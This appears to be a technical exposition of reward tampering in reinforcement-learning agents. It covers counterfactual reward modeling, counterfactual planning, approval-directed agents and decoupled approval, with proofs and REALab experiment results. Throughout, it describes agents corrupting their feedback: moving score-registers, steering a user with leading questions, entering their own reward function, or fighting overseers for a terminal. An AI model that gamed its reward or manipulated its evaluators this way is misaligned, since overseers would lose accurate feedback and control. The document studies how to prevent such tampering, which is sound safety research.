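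One of these is *counterfactual reward modeling*, which Everitt and colleagues analyze in their 2021 paper on reward tampering. They illustrate it with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent change the reward function. An ordinary agent's best plan is to use them to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collect everything.

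The counterfactual agent instead has a fixed *safe policy* of walking to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that under this policy its reward function would have come to reward diamonds, and so it collects diamonds. To evaluate a plan, it goes through four steps:

1. It predicts the states that the plan would lead to and the changes to its reward function along the way.
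2. From this whole sequence, it infers what the user intends.
3. It simulates the safe policy from the same starting point, to find out what the reward functions would have been.
4. It scores the states from step 1 with the reward functions from step 3. Averaging over many such simulations makes the estimate more reliable.

The diamonds count only if they are in the real goal area. But the agent gains nothing by altering the real reward function, because the scores come from the simulated one.

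Under three assumptions, the agent's only remaining reason to influence its real reward function is to learn more about the simulated one. First, the reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's actions, as it would if other people could read it and react. Second, it must not carry information about how the world works. Third, rewards must depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function's own settings. The incentive to learn more is usually welcome because it leads the agent to ask the user questions. Everitt and colleagues warn that it could also lead an agent to interrogate the user by force.

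The design protects the reward function but not the observations that go into it. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera, and even a reward function that correctly values diamonds will then count the pictures as diamonds. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. One of their remedies is to compute rewards from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of directly from the camera image.

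### Erasure inside the planning model

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* moves the counterfactual into the agent's planning. Holtman uses two diagrams to describe an agent. One shows the *learning world*, where the agent acts and collects data. The other shows the *planning world*, a model built from those data that the designers deliberately make different from reality. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and then takes that action in the real one.

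For an oracle, the designers change the planning world so that its inhabitants always see a blank screen. The oracle looks for the answer that best predicts what happens in that world, and always displays that answer to real people.

The oracle has no data on blank screens, so Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, which gave them as little information about the current question as a blank screen would. But a model can match all the past data and still be wrong about a new case. In Holtman's extreme example, a lookup table reproduces every observed change in the world without taking the agent's action into account. Random exploration and a preference for simpler models make such failures less likely.

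Holtman uses the same method for an agent that makes paperclips and has a terminal where people can enter a better reward function at any time. Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips or enter its own reward function, which gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. An ordinary planner would enter its own function. If people stood in the way, it would fight them for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning, because the reward is so large.

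In the counterfactual planner's planning world, the reward function now on the terminal stays in force forever. If the agent entered a new one there, it would make 10 fewer paperclips and later rewards would be calculated the same way, so it makes the paperclips. People can still enter a correction at the real terminal, and the agent then builds its next planning world around the corrected function.

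This agent doesn't need to predict what people would say under a default policy, but it also doesn't prepare for their corrections. If it currently gets rewards for paperclips, it puts all its resources into paperclips. An agent that uses counterfactual reward modeling can plan for several goals that it might turn out to have, which Everitt and colleagues think could make it more careful about side effects.

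Holtman also points out that the agent is indifferent only to the terminal's signal, so it might still dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. He proposes placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent an easier source of metal nearby. Another problem comes from the people in the planning world, whose terminal doesn't work. In simulations from Holtman's earlier research, they physically attacked the agent. The agent plans for that world, so the conflict can change its behavior in the real one.

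### Patience or an accurate model

| Design | Source of evidence about the counterfactual | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle with real erasures | Outcomes after people didn't see the answer | Time, and a willingness to lose some answers |
| Oracle with erasures only in its planning world | Outcomes after people did see an answer | A model that stays accurate in a case it has never observed |
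| Counterfactual reward modeling | The evaluator's responses to the agent's real behavior | A model of how the evaluator would have responded to the safe policy |
| Planner with an input terminal | None needed about future corrections | People who notice mistakes and correct them in time |

Holtman regards real erasures as a form of exploration. This suggests a compromise for agents, which could actually follow the default policy in a few randomly chosen episodes and record what the evaluator says. This would work well if each episode began with an uninfluenced evaluator. Hiding a forecast prevents that forecast from influencing anyone, but a user who has used an assistant for a year is still influenced by it on a day when it follows its default policy.

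In principle, a simulation can model the user as they were at the start. According to Everitt and colleagues, the agent can estimate the counterfactual reward function if the causal mechanisms behind it are learnable, stable and the same in the actual world as under the safe policy. If the agent gets those mechanisms wrong, it can regain influence over its own goal.

Suppose the child can ask its mother a plain question or a leading one, and the default policy is to ask the plain one. The numbers here are invented, except for the rewards of 10 and 1. The mother would answer a plain question with "banker" half the time and "doctor" the other half. A leading question never changes a "banker" answer, but it changes 80% of her "doctor" answers to "banker", so she then says "banker" 90% of the time.

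| How the child interprets the answer | Value of a plain question | Value of a leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for the effect of a leading question | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Takes every answer at face value | 5.5 | 9.1 |

With an accurate model, a child that hears "banker" after a leading question sees only a 56% chance (0.5/0.9) that its mother would have said so if asked plainly. The leading question gives the child less information and no advantage, so it asks plainly. With the faulty model, the child becomes certain of banking 90% of the time after a leading question, and trial-and-error training reinforces asking it. In 40% of cases, the child then goes into banking when its mother would have said "doctor" if asked plainly.

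The formal guarantee still holds here because it is relative to the agent's prior. A child that fully believed the faulty model would expect "banker" half the time from either question, so it would have no reason to choose the leading one. It could still end up with the wrong goal by accident. The incentive to ask leading questions returns when the child learns from experience that they lead to higher reward but doesn't correct its view of what the answers mean.

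Even a perfect model gives a bad result if the designers choose the wrong default policy. In the rocks and diamonds example, the user corrects the reward function only when the agent comes by. Designers might choose standing still as the safest default, since it influences the user least, but the correction would then never happen in the counterfactual world, and the agent would collect rocks. It would go on collecting them even after a real visit to the user, because its scores come from a world without that visit.

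Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore real corrections in this way. They propose making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process, so that the user can replace it with one that follows the current reward function. Armstrong and colleagues see a conflict between allowing corrections and preventing rigging, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To make it unriggable, designers would have to settle the details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether an "almost unriggable" compromise would be easier to specify and to change later.

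## Decoupled approval: the algorithms and what is proved

In decoupled approval, the real evaluator scores an action that may differ from the one the agent takes. The agent therefore does not need a model of how its evaluator would have responded to different behavior, as it would if it learned from a fixed counterfactual. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published two algorithms of this kind and proved that neither reinforces tampering if tampering changes all scores by the same amount.

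### Approval-directed agents

The idea comes from Paul Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, which contrasts two ways for an agent to choose actions. A goal-directed agent takes the action it expects to have the best outcome. An *approval-directed* agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each action after long consideration, and takes the one with the highest estimate.

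An approval-directed chess program plays the moves its overseer would approve of, so it passes over a brilliant move that the overseer would reject. Each move has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of play. Christiano thought this was acceptable because the overseer's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so one person can oversee many agents, and an agent can estimate what that person would say after hours of thought about a decision that takes a fraction of a second. He also expected mistakes to do less damage, because an overseer who rates carelessly would get a careless agent but not one that works against them.

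In the version closest to machine learning, the agent learns to predict ratings from examples. The overseer can rate any action at any past moment, including actions the agent didn't take. Christiano claimed that such an agent would make no effort to manipulate the ratings, and gave an example when a reader questioned this. Suppose one action would raise all of the overseer's ratings by 0.2, but the overseer always rates a second action 0.1 higher than the first. The agent takes the second action, because the extra 0.2 would apply to both ratings and can't change which is higher. Uesato and colleagues later proved a result of this kind for two standard learning algorithms.

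### From proposals to independent queries

Uesato and colleagues explain their method by starting from a simpler one that would be impractical:

1. The agent sends its supervisor a written description of the action it proposes to take.
2. The supervisor scores the proposal.
3. The agent carries out the action.
4. Training uses the score from step 2.

An action that tampers with the supervisor does so after the supervisor has scored it. The supervisor could also block any proposal with a low score. But the supervisor has to be available before every action, which defeats the purpose of most automation.

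Decoupled approval removes the wait and uses random sampling instead. The agent requests a score for a *query action*, which it samples independently of the action it carries out. The agent may have tampered with the supervisor by the time the score arrives, but it sampled the query action independently of the tampering.

Under either procedure, the supervisor still has to read the query. In his follow-up essay *Abstract approval-direction* (Arbital), Christiano warns that training could produce actions that distort the reader's judgment just by being described. This matters most when the actions are themselves pieces of text.

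Designers also have to choose which queries to ask. In the 2017 work on corrupted rewards, the agent received reports about randomly drawn states. In decoupled approval, the agent asks only about its current state and samples the action in the query from its policy. The supervisor therefore spends time on situations that arise and on actions the agent is reasonably likely to take.

### The corrupt feedback MDP

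The proofs use a model called a *corrupt feedback MDP*. It adds three things to an ordinary Markov decision process: a set of queries the agent can ask, a set of possible answers, and a corruption function c. Each step has four parts:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k.
2. The evaluator's true feedback is d = δ(s, k), where δ is the *feedback function*.
3. The world moves to a new state s′, which depends on s and a.
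4. The agent observes c(s′, k, d).

The action affects the observed feedback through the new state, s′. If the assistant recommends the addictive game, the user in s′ is in a generous mood, which changes the score.

Kumar and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning uses reward both to measure how well the agent has done and to train it. The corrupt feedback MDP separates these uses. The true reward function r is part of the task and is used only to evaluate the agent, which need never observe it. The agent's designer chooses the feedback function δ, which might return rewards, demonstrations or approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where the query is always the action taken (k = a) and the feedback is the reward (δ = r).

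In decoupled approval, each query names an action, and δ(s, k) is the evaluator's approval of that action. The proofs assume this approval is accurate, so that an agent choosing the most approved action at every step also does best in the long run.

As the no-free-lunch theorem implies, learning also requires some limit on corruption. Uesato and colleagues assume *additive query-independent corruption*:

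c(s, k, d) = d + c_s

In each state s, corruption adds a fixed offset c_s to the evaluator's score. The offset can be any size and every state can be corrupt, whereas the 2017 theorems allowed only a limited number of corrupt states. But within a state, the offset must be the same for every query. This reasonably describes a button that adds ten points to the score, or a mood that makes a user equally generous about everything.

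Real rating scales rarely allow exact addition, because they have a maximum. On a scale that stops at 10, the user's 6-point good mood raises tidying the inbox from 7 to 10 instead of 13, and recommending the game from 2 to 8, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2. The proofs don't cover this case. But with only two actions, the maximum can weaken the training signal but can't reverse it, since the game never gets a higher rating than tidying, whatever the user's mood. The more important half of the assumption is that the corruption affects all queries in the same way.

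Without decoupling, even this mild form of corruption can mislead an agent that learns from accurate approval. Suppose tampering lowers approval by 1 point and raises the probability of a corrupt state by one percentage point. According to a calculation in the paper's appendix, the agent does better by tampering whenever the offset in that state is above 1/0.01 = 100.

### The policy gradient algorithm

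*Decoupled approval policy gradients*, or DA-PG, repeat the following steps:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy π(· | s).
3. Draw a query k from the same policy, independently of a.
4. Carry out a, which moves the world to s′.
5. Receive the observed approval for k, d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
6. Update the policy: θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇θ log π(k | s).

The update in step 6 changes the probability of the query, not of the action the agent took. The action affects learning only through its effect on the next state. Setting k = a in step 3 would make the procedure ordinary policy gradient training on approval.

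The following table shows all four combinations for the assistant, on a scale without a ceiling.

| Action carried out | Action scored | True approval | Added by the user's mood | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the inbox | Tidy the inbox | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Tidy the inbox | Recommend the game | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Recommend the game | Tidy the inbox | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Recommend the game | Recommend the game | 2 | 6 | 8 |

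Ordinary training produces only the first and last rows, where the game scores 8 and tidying scores 7. With decoupling, all four rows occur. If the assistant is equally likely to choose either action, tidying averages 10 and the game averages 5, which matches the true gap of 5. If it recommends the game 90% of the time, the averages rise to 12.4 and 7.4, and the gap is still 5.

### Why the corruption cancels

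More generally, under additive query-independent corruption, the average DA-PG update in any state equals the average update ordinary training would make without corruption (Proposition 7). The proof has four steps.

1. Substitute the corruption function into the average update:

𝔼[(δ(s, k) + c_s′) · ∇θ log π(k | s)]

2. Split it into a part with the true approval and a part with the offset:

𝔼[δ(s, k) · ∇θ log π(k | s)] + 𝔼[c_s′ · ∇θ log π(k | s)]

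3. The offset depends on the next state, which depends on the action a. The gradient term depends only on the query k. Since the agent draws a and k independently, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

𝔼[c_s′] · 𝔼[∇θ log π(k | s)]

4. The second factor is zero. Written out, it is the sum over all queries of π(k | s) · ∇θ log π(k | s), which simplifies to the sum of ∇θ π(k | s). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total can't change when θ does, and its gradient is zero.

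Only the part with the true approval remains. If k equaled a, step 3 would fail, because the offset would be larger exactly when the update concerned a tampering action.

The offset disappears only on average. Each update still contains it, and this noise slows learning. In the assistant example, with both actions equally likely, a 6-point mood means that training needs about three times as many scores to estimate the direction of the update equally well. With a 60-point mood, it needs about a hundred times as many. (These figures come from the variance of the update, which the paper doesn't calculate.) Subtracting the average score before each update, a standard remedy, removes some of the noise but not the part that changes from one action to the next. An agent that could corrupt its feedback massively might therefore learn almost nothing, although it would have no systematic push toward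 tampering.

Uesato and colleagues define two guarantees. A method has *aligned update incentives* if its average update never lowers the policy's expected true approval in any state. It has *aligned convergence incentives* if the policy ends up choosing the most approved action. They prove that DA-PG has aligned update incentives for a simple policy that mixes two fixed experts and learns only how much weight to give each. If one expert tidies inboxes and the other recommends games, the average update moves weight toward whichever has the higher true approval. For neural networks, they can't prove that training reaches the best policy, but the same is true of policy gradient methods without corruption.

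Neither the algorithm nor the proof requires an evaluator who can recognize tampering. This is an advantage over methods that penalize detected tampering, because those methods reward an agent for finding tampering that nobody detects. But an evaluator who doesn't recognize tampering won't discourage it either. If a tampering action and an honest one deserve equal approval, DA-PG doesn't steer the agent toward the honest one.

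### The Q-learning algorithm

*Q-learning* stores an estimated value Q(s, a) for every action in every state, and usually takes the action with the highest value. Occasionally it picks an action at random, so that it keeps learning about the others. The decoupled version, DA-QL, draws an action and a query separately, both according to the current values. It then updates only the value of the query:

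Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, k) + α · d̃

The step size α is

α = α₀ / (M(s) · π_K(k | s))

where α₀ is a constant, M(s) counts the agent's visits to the state, and π_K(k | s) is the probability of asking about k. Dividing by this probability is an *importance-sampling correction*. An action with a 5% chance of being the query gets an update only once in 20 visits, but the update is 20 times larger than it would be without the correction. On average, every action's value therefore moves at the same rate. The algorithm also keeps the probability of every query above a fixed minimum, so that no single step becomes too large.

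Proposition 9 describes the average change in a value at each step:

h₁ · (δ(s, k) − Q(s, k)) + h₂

Both h₁, which is positive, and h₂, which contains the expected corruption, are the same for every query. So h₂ cancels when we compare two actions, and the average update moves the gap between their values toward the gap between their true approvals.

Proposition 10 adds that, with probability 1, the gap in values converges to the gap in approval. The values may be wrong, because corruption can raise all of them equally, but the agent needs only their order. The proof adapts a 1993 argument for ordinary Q-learning. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough for the agent to correct any initial error, but fast enough for the noise to die out. Step sizes proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements.

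This argument requires a finite number of states and actions, and the agent must keep returning to each state. The second condition fails if an assistant permanently changes a user, because the assistant can never return to the user's earlier state to learn more about it.

### How tampering can return without a causal path

Without the importance-sampling correction, a decoupled agent can still learn to tamper. Uesato and colleagues show this with an example that has two actions and two states, where each action leads to its own state. The honest action has a true approval of 1 and leads to a state with no corruption. The tampering action has a true approval of 0 and leads to a state that adds 10 to every score.

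An agent without decoupling observes a 1 for honesty and a 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, for any given policy, honest queries score 1 point higher on average. Yet when the experimenters ran DA-QL without the correction, the tampering action had the higher value on almost every step. The values went through a cycle:

1. The agent mostly tampers, and mostly asks about tampering. Those queries score about 10.
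2. Occasionally it asks about the honest action. While the agent is tampering, this query scores about 11, so the value of honesty slowly rises.
3. Eventually honesty has the higher value. The agent starts acting honestly and asking mostly about honesty.
4. The corruption stops, and honest queries now score only 1. The value of honesty collapses.
5. The agent rarely asks about tampering any more, so the value of tampering stays near 10. The agent returns to tampering, and the cycle starts again.

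This is an example of *confounding*, in which a common cause makes two things go together although neither affects the other. For any fixed policy the action and the query are independent, but the policy changes during training. When it makes tampering more likely, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Queries about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated scores without causing them.

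The correction breaks the cycle at step 5. The agent still rarely asks about tampering, but each query about it now causes a large update. On average, the value of tampering falls as fast as the value of honesty, and the value of honesty remains higher.

Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times from random starting values and counted the runs in which the honest action had the higher value more than 80% of the time.

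| Method | Runs that favored the honest action |
|---|---|
| DA-QL with the correction | 98% |
| DA-QL without the correction | 15% |
| Q-learning on approval, without decoupling | 0% |

Without the correction, the results depended on the starting values. An agent that initially preferred honesty often kept that preference, because it rarely tampered and so rarely received an inflated score. An agent without decoupling learned to tamper from the same starting values. Imperfect decoupling may therefore still be useful where tampering is initially rare.

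DA-PG favored the honest action in 95% of its runs, compared with 0% for the version without decoupling. In the runs that failed, the agent initially preferred tampering so strongly that it hardly ever tried the alternative. The policy gradient update already divides by the probability of the query, since ∇θ log π(k | s) = ∇θ π(k | s) / π(k | s), so it needs no separate correction.

Causal influence diagrams would not reveal this problem. DA-QL has the same diagram and the same feedback function with or without the correction, and no arrow leads from the query to the corruption in either case. Uesato and colleagues conclude that one has to analyze the learning algorithm itself, not just the quantity it appears to maximize.

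### Tampering that raises only its own score

Uesato and colleagues say that their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action is *self-aggrandizing*, meaning that taking it raises the observed feedback specifically for queries about that same action. A good mood raises a user's scores for everything, but a recommendation that turns the user into an enthusiast for the game would raise the score for recommending the game and not the score for tidying the inbox.

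A small change to the two-action example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that tampering still adds 10 points, but only to queries about tampering. A query about the honest action always scores 1. A query about tampering scores 10 if the agent tampers at that step and 0 otherwise, so its average score is 10p, where p is the probability that the agent tampers at that step. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's numbers.

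| Probability of tampering (p) | Average score, honest query | Average score, tampering query | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.1 | Less tampering |
| 5% | 1 | 0.5 | Less tampering |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | No change on average |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | More tampering |
| 90% | 1 | 9 | More tampering |

Tampering beats honest work once p is above 0.1. In the proof of Proposition 7, the failure comes at step 3. The corruption now depends on the query as well as on the action, so its average no longer separates from the gradient term. The average update becomes

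(10p − 1) · ∇θ p

which moves the policy toward tampering if p is above 0.1 and away from it if p is below.

Decoupling still helps here, since an ordinary agent would learn to tamper from any starting point where it sometimes tries it. But the protection now holds only if the agent's initial probability of tampering is below a threshold, which is generally the gap in true approval divided by the size of the boost. With a gap of 1 point, the threshold is 1% if tampering adds 100 points and 0.1% if it adds 1,000. Under query-independent corruption, the size of the offset doesn't affect the direction of learning, so a more capable agent gains nothing from finding a stronger way to tamper. Self-aggrandizing actions remove that guarantee, because stronger tampering lowers the threshold.

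A limited rating scale helps by capping how much tampering can raise a score. If tidying deserves a 7 out of 10 and the game deserves a 2, tampering can add at most 8 points to the game's score. The threshold is then the 5-point difference in deserved scores divided by 8, so the assistant would have to recommend the game more than 62.5% of the time before training reinforced it.

Christiano had noticed the same dependence in his exchange with the reader of his essay. He considered an overseer who disapproves of being hacked but, once hacked, would approve of it and disapprove of doing nothing. An approval-directed agent hacks this overseer only if it already considers the hacking likely enough, so its expectation can be self-fulfilling. Christiano thought it unclear whether a real system would hack the overseer.

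Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee might cover such cases. If the agent is unlikely enough to choose a self-aggrandizing action at each step, training should usually still move in the right direction. They suspect that this explains why their method also worked in 3D simulations that broke the assumption, but they leave the proof to future work. Such a guarantee would be most useful for agents that start out with little tendency to tamper. It would need some margin for noise, since a run of unlucky updates could push the probability of self-aggrandizing actions above the threshold.

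### When the evaluator stays changed

Myopic optimization and decoupling cut different paths from an action to a score.

| Training method | Does an action get credit for inflating the score at the same step? | Does it get credit for inflating later scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Myopic training on approval | Yes | No |
| Decoupled approval | No, if the corruption is query-independent | No |

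Myopic optimization may be enough when the agent has no opportunity to tamper while doing its job well. Uesato and colleagues expect this to be less common in practice, because people will probably approve or reject large actions, such as instructions to a lower-level program, which can include tampering. David Lindner, who works on a related method for language models, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that his method doesn't prevent all bad behavior either, because the agent can still have an incentive to seek high approval within a single step.

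Decoupling in turn depends on approval. If the agent doesn't carry out the query action, that action has no consequences to observe, so the score has to include the evaluator's forecast of what they would be.

Neither technique restores an evaluator who has already changed. Suppose that each day the assistant has a 2% chance of recommending the game, and that a single recommendation makes the user a permanent enthusiast, who adds 10 points to the score for recommending it. On the first day the chance of an inflated score is 2%, well below the 10% threshold from the two-action example. But the chance that the user is already an enthusiast grows daily, reaching 11% after six days. If the assistant can't tell which users are enthusiasts, recommending the game now has the higher average score, and training reinforces it.

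No single recommendation gets credit for a later score in this calculation. The enthusiasts give the game higher scores whatever the assistant is currently doing, and the assistant learns from those scores. The problem is a corrupted source of feedback, as with the persuaded supervisor who gives the same wrong answer from every room. Counterfactual reward modeling addresses this, but only with an accurate model of the user. A simpler precaution would be to collect some scores from people who have never used the assistant.

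### Approving of actions that nobody takes

Decoupled approval requires more of the evaluator than ordinary ratings do. If the assistant has filed an inbox, the user can look at the result before rating it. But if the assistant recommends the game and requests feedback on filing the inbox, the user has to imagine how the filing would have gone. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this may make approval harder to give, because the evaluator has to predict the effects of an action that was never taken.

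Their replies are mostly suggestions for further research. Designers can choose actions that people find natural to judge. For example, it is easier to say whether a robot should go to the kitchen than whether it should send a particular current to a motor. The supervisor could also get help from the agent in training, known as *amplification*, or use *debate*, which structures the task to make judging it as easy as possible. But the agent's advice about a query would give it another way to influence the score.

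The paper's experiments also used far more feedback than people could provide. Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based systems that learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. But people gave that feedback on what the agent was actually doing, so it is weak evidence of how quickly they could judge actions the agent didn't take.

Christiano's main reply to the demand for foresight is that judging an action takes less knowledge than judging a whole future. In Arbital's example, an AI system has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To guide the system, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given what the system knows, and doesn't need to know where it actually is. This judgment gets harder as systems come to know more than their overseers. Christiano calls it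 an open question whether people with AI assistance could keep up.

An overseer who knows more than the agent can also cause trouble. In the Arbital essay on approval-directed agents, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives a score of 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to the other, the agent expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking another route, so it crosses and accepts a 1% chance of disaster.

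Christiano suggests two remedies and recommends using both. The overseer can give the high rating to the action that is best given what the agent knows. The overseer can also make the ratings reflect the stakes, for example by giving −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. The expected score for crossing is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01, so the agent takes the other route. When the agent is uncertain about something the overseer knows, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order.

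The sizes also determine which mistakes the agent learns to avoid first. If an evaluator gives nearly equal scores when the choice hardly matters and very different ones when it does, training will concentrate on the important choices. Uesato and colleagues consider this an advantage over training an agent to copy demonstrations, which can penalize a trivial departure from the demonstration as much as a disastrous one.

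Ideally, though, the scores would also change as the agent improves. A chess sacrifice may be the best move for a player who can find the right continuation but a blunder for one who can't. The evaluator should therefore judge an action by what the agent would do next at its current skill level, not by what an expert would do. Uesato and colleagues think people may find this unnatural. In their experiments, a program that had already learned the task gave the approval and judged each action as if expert play would follow.

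## Decoupled approval tested in simulated worlds

The proofs for decoupled approval assume that corruption adds the same amount to every score, and the strongest of them covers only a finite set of states and actions. Uesato and colleagues also tested the method on neural networks that receive camera images as input, in a world where tampering follows from the physics instead of from a formula. They believed that nobody had studied tampering incentives in such agents before. Their main experiments used REALab, a 3D simulation that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind for this purpose.

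### A score stored in two blocks

REALab stores feedback in the positions of objects that the agent can push, carry or throw. Kumar and colleagues call these objects *registers*. REALab has no reward channel outside the game world.

The main type of register consists of a *base block* and an *offset block*. To record a score of 3, the program places the offset block 3 units from the base block's *original* position. The agent then receives the *current* distance between the two blocks, measured along one axis.

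How long tampering lasts therefore depends on which block the agent moves. If it pushes the offset block 5 units further out, the current reading is 5 too high, but the program repositions that block correctly when it records the next score. If the agent pushes the base block 5 units the other way, the program still places the offset block relative to the base block's old position, so the current reading and every later one are 5 too high. The following table shows both cases, with invented scores and a push at the first step.

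| Step | True score | Reading after a push to the offset block | Reading after a push to the base block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The blocks represent the person who gives the feedback. For a personal assistant, moving the offset block is like putting the user in a good mood for one rating, and moving the base block is like permanently changing the user's preferences.

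An agent that adds up all its future rewards can gain far more from lasting corruption than from collecting objects. With 500 steps left, a 5-unit shift in the base block adds 2,500 to the agent's observed total, while collecting an object worth 10 adds 10. In the experiments, ordinary agents trained on returns roughly 300 times larger than those of an agent whose reward was secure.

### The Unlock Door task

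In the main task, *Unlock Door*, the agent moves around a large room containing small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points is in a second room, behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

The approval came from a neural network instead of a person. Uesato and colleagues first trained an agent on the task with a secure reward that no block could affect, and this agent learned to estimate the total future reward after each action. The approval for a query action was the estimate for that action minus the average estimate across all available actions. As an invented example, if the estimates were 12 points for a step forward, 11.5 for a left turn and 11 for a right turn, the approvals would be 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

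This evaluator gave accurate advice about collecting apples but was not trained to discourage tampering. Uesato and colleagues chose it because real evaluators will often fail to recognize tampering.

The comparison included four main kinds of agent:

- an agent trained in the standard way, on the sum of the rewards it read from the blocks;
- *Approval QL* and *Approval PG*, which used Q-learning and policy gradients to learn myopically from approval of the action they had just taken;
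- DA-QL and DA-PG, the decoupled versions, which learned from approval of a separately drawn query action;
- the agent with the secure reward.

Each approval agent trained for about 100 million steps, and the standard agent trained for three times as many hours. The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any time. The return in the table is the average number of points the agent really earned.

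| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval QL | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without the importance-sampling correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval PG | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them to new positions and ignored the apples. It earned about as much as an agent that picked up one small apple and stopped.

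The figure in the last row is 6%, even though an agent with a secure reward gains nothing by moving the blocks. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from an accidental collision, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. DA-PG moved the blocks no more often than the secure agent, which serves as the baseline here.

The threshold of 10 is high compared with the approvals. A shift of 5 would not count as tampering, although it could easily outweigh the difference in approval between two actions, so the tampering rates could be too low. However, an agent that spent much of its time on small shifts would collect fewer apples, and DA-PG's return was close to the secure agent's.

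### How much decoupling added

Most of the reduction in tampering came from myopic training on approval, before decoupling was added. If 6% is the rate of accidental tampering, the standard agent was 72 percentage points above it. With Q-learning, myopic training on approval removed 52 of those points, and decoupling removed another 14. With policy gradients, myopic training removed 60 points and decoupling another 12.

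The first of these steps changed the time horizon and also replaced the reward with advice from a network that had already solved the task. That advice probably explains much of the rise in return from 1.0 to 9.5 or 13.4, since the approval agents had to learn only which action the network preferred. No agent in the comparison learned from approval without myopic optimization, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. The standard agent also used a form of Q-learning, so the 60 points for policy gradients include the effect of changing the algorithm.

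The second step is a much cleaner test because Approval PG and DA-PG had the same network, evaluator and training time, and differed only in which action the evaluator scored. Decoupling reduced tampering by two-thirds with policy gradients and by about half with Q-learning. It also raised the Q-learning agent's return from 9.5 to 11.9. The policy-gradient agent's rise from 13.4 to 13.7 is too small to mean much, because returns varied by up to about a point between training runs.

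The agents' behavior matches the theory. The Approval QL agent collected apples until its route took it close to a register. It then picked up or threw the blocks, because this immediately raised that action's score, and later returned to the apples. It did not seek out registers. The DA-QL agent walked past the registers.

The experimenters decided how often the task would bring an agent close to a register. Kumar and colleagues report that they had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples. When the registers were too far away, agents never explored enough to discover that moving them increased the reward they received. At a somewhat shorter distance, agents with standard training would probably find the registers while myopic agents would rarely pass them, so decoupling would make little difference. At a shorter distance still, decoupling would matter more. The 52 and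 14 points therefore depend partly on how the experimenters arranged the room, and Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing from them. A personal assistant is in constant contact with the user as it works, so its situation resembles a room with registers beside every apple.

DA-QL still tampered twice as often as the secure agent. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the importance-sampling correction works less well in a neural network than in a table. A large update to one action's value can change the other values in a network, but not in a table. They don't test this explanation. The correction did help, since tampering rose from 12% to 19% without it.

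The results for each agent are averages over two training runs, measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agent, whose rates varied by 20 points across three runs. A gap of 12 or 14 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But two runs are too few to reliably reveal rare failures. In the two-action example, DA-PG failed in 5 of 100 runs. If it failed equally often in Unlock Door, two runs would have a 90% chance of showing no failure.

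### Why a shifted score does less harm than a shifted instruction

Agents also moved the blocks by accident. Random actions often shifted a register for the rest of an episode, adding a constant to every later reading. For agents that learn from approval, this constant adds noise but doesn't make one action look better than another.

The same accidents did much more damage to agents that learned by imitation. Their register held a number representing the action a demonstrator would take. A shift of 2 turns action 3 into action 5, so the agent learned to copy a move the demonstrator never made. Two imitation methods had returns of 14.0 when their instructions bypassed the blocks. When the instructions were stored in the blocks, one return fell by about half and the other by about three-quarters. Uesato and colleagues attribute this largely to the design of the registers, and a more robust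 encoding of actions might avoid it.

Constant shifts are also the kind of corruption that the theorem covers, so an experiment in which accidents mostly produce them favors decoupled approval.

### Penalizing tampering that a detector catches

Uesato and colleagues also tried penalizing the standard agent when a trained detector caught it tampering. The agent still tampered in 84% of episodes, and its mean return was only 1.2.

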